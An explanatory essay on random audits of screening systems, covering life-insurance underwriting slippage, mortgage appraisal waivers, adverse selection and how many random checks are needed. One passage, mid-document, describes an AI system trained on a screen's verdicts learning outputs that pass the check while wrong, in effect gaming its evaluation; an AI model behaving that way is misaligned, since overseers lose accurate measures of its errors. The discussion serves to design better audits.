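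Some slippage is to be expected whenever an insurer asks for less evidence, as Hu and Kocisak (2026) point out in *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, so a slippage of 12 percent doesn't mean the programmes have failed. In their example, putting a 35-year-old man in too good a class on a $250,000 policy costs the insurer $69 in expected claims. That may be worth paying to avoid a laboratory test or to keep a customer who would otherwise give up. An insurer can make this calculation only because it has paid for checks on people it was ready to accept.

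Klein and Li found that random holdouts fell from 8 percent of eligible cases in 2019 to 4 percent in 2022, while the share of applications eligible for the fast route grew. Gen Re reported 9 percent for 2024, but it surveyed a different group of companies, so the higher figure may not reflect a real increase. About four in 10 insurers in the Gen Re survey used no random holdouts.

### Houses that nobody appraises

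Mortgage companies have more data than life insurers but, in some ways, less evidence about their mistakes. Fannie Mae lets lenders skip the appraisal on some houses. It then accepts the contract price as the value for a purchase, or an estimate from the lender or borrower for a refinancing, according to its *Value Acceptance (Appraisal Waiver) Fact Sheet* (2025). Freddie Mac's software compares the stated value with estimates from its own models. In 2025, both companies raised the loan limit for waivers on purchases from 80 to 90 percent of the house's value, Independent Banker reported.

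According to the Appraisal Institute, 28 percent of the two companies' loans had waivers in March 2026. The share was about 23 percent the previous October, according to Working RE's *2026 Market Update*, and nearly 50 percent during the refinancing boom of 2021. Lenders sometimes use waivers for reasons unrelated to the house. McNamara (2026), in *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch*, reports that two lenders were using waivers to avoid delays and higher fees as a new reporting format shrank an ageing pool of appraisers.

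Freddie Mac researchers Karamon and McManus (2024), in *Lowering Credit Risk*, compared 3.3 million loans that had appraisal waivers with 2.3 million that met the same basic requirements but had an appraisal. They adjusted for credit scores, debts and other recorded differences, and left out missed payments that the company had permitted during the pandemic. They found that loans with waivers defaulted 13.9 percent less often, at a rate of 0.55 percent instead of an expected 0.64 percent.

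Many of the loans in the comparison group had an appraisal because Freddie Mac's software did not offer a waiver. If the software recognises doubtful values, those loans should default more often whether or not an appraiser visits, so the comparison does not show that appraisals make loans worse, or even that skipping them is harmless. In a footnote, Karamon and McManus report trying to correct for the software's selection of loans. The corrected effect was 57 percent smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the original estimate.

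Defaults are also a poor measure of whether the stated values were right. Borrowers with waivers more often refinanced again, which paid off their loans early and removed any chance of default on them. House prices rose for most of the period, so an owner who was struggling with payments could often sell even if the original value had been too high. An overvaluation of 10 percent might therefore not show up in defaults until prices fell.

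A purchase with an appraisal waiver still produces a price that a buyer agreed to pay. A refinancing with a waiver produces neither a sale price nor an appraisal, and about half of refinancings with no cash taken out now have a waiver. Fannie Mae (2024) uses data from appraisals to decide which loans can do without one, so each waiver leaves it with one fewer recent appraisal to use in future decisions.

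In Karamon and McManus's data, appraisers disproportionately get condominiums and homes with small loans, in addition to the types of home that the rules exclude from waivers. Other things being equal, the odds of a waiver were about 43 percent lower for loans under $125,000 than for loans of around $200,000, and about 19 percent lower for condominiums than for ordinary houses. They were about 22 percent higher in planned developments, where houses tend to be alike. Bosshardt, Doerner and Xu (2022), in *Mortgage Appraisal Waivers and Prepayment Speeds*, found that loans to riskier borrowers are also more likely to go to appraisers.

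Appraisers may not be especially good at these cases. Inside Mortgage Finance's *FHFA Working Paper Touts Benefit Of Automated Valuation Models* describes a study of loans from 2012 to 2016 in which more than a quarter of rural appraisals exceeded the contract price by over 5 percent. The researchers concluded that automated estimates might be more accurate, particularly in rural areas. But the study used only completed loans. A low appraisal can lead a buyer to cancel or renegotiate, so the data probably left out some appraisals below the original price.

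A next step would be to appraise a random share of the houses that qualify for waivers, much as insurers check a random share of applicants, and compare the results with the values lenders submitted. The appraisers should not know those values, because they would then tend to confirm them. Karamon and McManus cite research showing that appraisers who know the contract price are more likely to arrive at a figure at least that high.

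### When someone knows what the screen accepts

Adverse selection requires a better-informed party with a choice, and both of these systems have one. Applicants know whether they smoke, and an insurer that skips the laboratory test has to rely on what they report. In Seeman and Herzog's data, 40 percent of the more than 1,400 confirmed tobacco users had not disclosed their use. Random holdouts found more undisclosed use than the audits did, because laboratories test for a substance the body makes from nicotine, while a doctor may never have asked about tobacco.

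People who learn what a screen lets through can raise its error rate without any change to the model. Suppose an insurer tests its rules on 1,000 past applicants and finds that it would have accepted 40 smokers as non-smokers, or 4 percent. People then learn that the policy needs no laboratory test, and 60 more smokers apply, say they don't smoke, and are accepted. The rate rises to 100 in 1,060, or 9.4 percent. If the insurer repeated its test on the old applicants, it would still find 4 percent.

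Seeman and Herzog found that undisclosed tobacco use rose over the years, and they mention growing awareness of policies without laboratory tests as a possible cause of rising slippage. But among programmes with several consecutive years of data, about as many had falling rates of undisclosed tobacco use as rising ones, so the overall increase may mostly reflect new programmes joining the study.

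Mortgage lenders may have an incentive to save waivers for houses they suspect are overvalued, although Fannie Mae forbids this. Under Freddie Mac's programme, a lender that uses a waiver is no longer responsible for the property's value, condition or marketability. FHFA OIG, the inspector general of the agency that supervises both companies, noted in 2018 that without a waiver, defects in value could force a lender to buy the loan back. Milliman (2026), a consulting firm, attributes a slight fall in its estimate of future buybacks to the growing use of waivers. Fewer buybacks could therefore mean that lenders are answerable for fewer mistakes, not necessarily that their loans are better.

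The finding that waivers go to less risky borrowers does not rule out this kind of selection, because it is based on recorded features such as credit scores. A lender exploiting a waiver would be using information the software didn't have. Inspecting a small random sample of the houses with waivers could check for this without defeating the purpose of a waiver.

An AI system can come to resemble a dishonest applicant if its training rewards outputs that pass a screen, even if the system cannot tell which outputs are wrong. As with training on human ratings, errors that the screen catches become rarer, while errors that it misses remain or even spread.

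The resemblance depends on whether a company uses its screen's verdicts to change or choose its model. If it adds the screen after training and never uses the verdicts this way, nothing favours the errors that pass. Choosing among a few finished versions by their pass rates favours such errors somewhat, and training directly on the verdicts favours them much more. The effect also depends on how closely passing the check matches being right. There is little room for it when the check compares an answer with a known correct number, but plenty when the check scores how convincing a summary seems.

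This is an argument by analogy, and the insurance figures cannot be used to estimate how large the effect would be in an AI system. Random checks help in both cases because nobody can predict which items they will cover. Seeman and Herzog note that applicants answer more truthfully when they know they might be tested. A company that trains its model on the results of random checks needs a separate set of random checks to measure the errors that remain.

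### How many random checks are enough

If a share *p* of the accepted items are wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no error is

P(no errors found) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 2 percent, there is a 13 percent chance of finding no errors in 100 checks. The table gives this chance for other error rates and numbers of checks.

| True error rate | 50 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
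|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Setting the chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 checks find no error, the error rate is probably below 1 percent, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5 percent of the time. The number of accepted items hardly affects this limit as long as it is much larger than the sample, but an error rate of 1 percent across 10 million items would still mean 100,000 errors.

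A small sample with no errors is weak evidence that errors are rare. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts confirmed 35 of the 40 answers an AI system was least confident about, and all 24 in a random sample of the others. The researchers concluded that the accuracy was comparable to that of careful manual work. But finding no errors in 24 answers is compatible with an error rate as high as almost 12 percent, close to the 12.5 percent found among the least confident answers.

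*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reports that reviewers found no errors in 40 tasks that an AI audit had passed. The researchers declined to use this result to set an upper limit on the error rate for the whole audit, partly because the reviewers could be wrong too. If a reviewer catches only 70 percent of errors, 300 checks that find no errors put the upper limit at about 1.4 percent instead of 1 percent.

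A company can spread its checks across confidence levels, as long as it picks cases at random within each level and weights the results by the level's size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this on exam questions answered by GPT-5.5. With 200 checks, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when each level got checks in proportion to its size, and by 4.6 points when every level got the same number. Simple random sampling would be off by about 2.8 points, so dividing the checks equally can be less accurate than not dividing them by confidence at all.

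Using a second AI model as the checker may save little human work, because people first have to measure that model's errors. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model with an AI judge on the same exam. Even under favourable assumptions, only six pairings would have needed fewer human checks than having people examine the answers directly.

### What a random check costs

Each random check takes a reviewer away from a referred item, where errors are more common. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 30 percent of the referred items and 2 percent of the accepted ones were wrong. A reviewer who catches four errors in five finds about one error for every four referred items checked, but only one for about every 60 accepted items. If the company moves 20 of its 200 daily reviews to accepted items, its reviewers catch about 4.5 fewer errors a day.

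After 15 days the company has made 300 random checks, and about 67 more errors have gone through as a result. If the checks confirm that 2 percent of accepted items are wrong, the company has gained only reassurance. If they suggest 6 percent, it has discovered about 32 extra errors a day that its review records did not show, and it can let the model settle a smaller share of items.

The checks are most useful when a company knows little about the errors in its unchecked cases. Seeman and Herzog advise insurers to check a high percentage of cases at first, sometimes all of them in a pilot, and to cut back once they are comfortable with the results. A new model or a change in who submits cases would be a good reason to increase the checks again.

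Rare but serious errors are hard to track with random checks. In figures from the Society of Actuaries (2019), about 1 percent of random holdouts led to an outright refusal. A small insurer that made 450 random checks a year would expect to find only four or five such people, too few to tell whether the problem was growing. To be reasonably sure that an error affects fewer than one accepted item in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 random checks that found no such error, so it also has to check the cases where it already suspects trouble.
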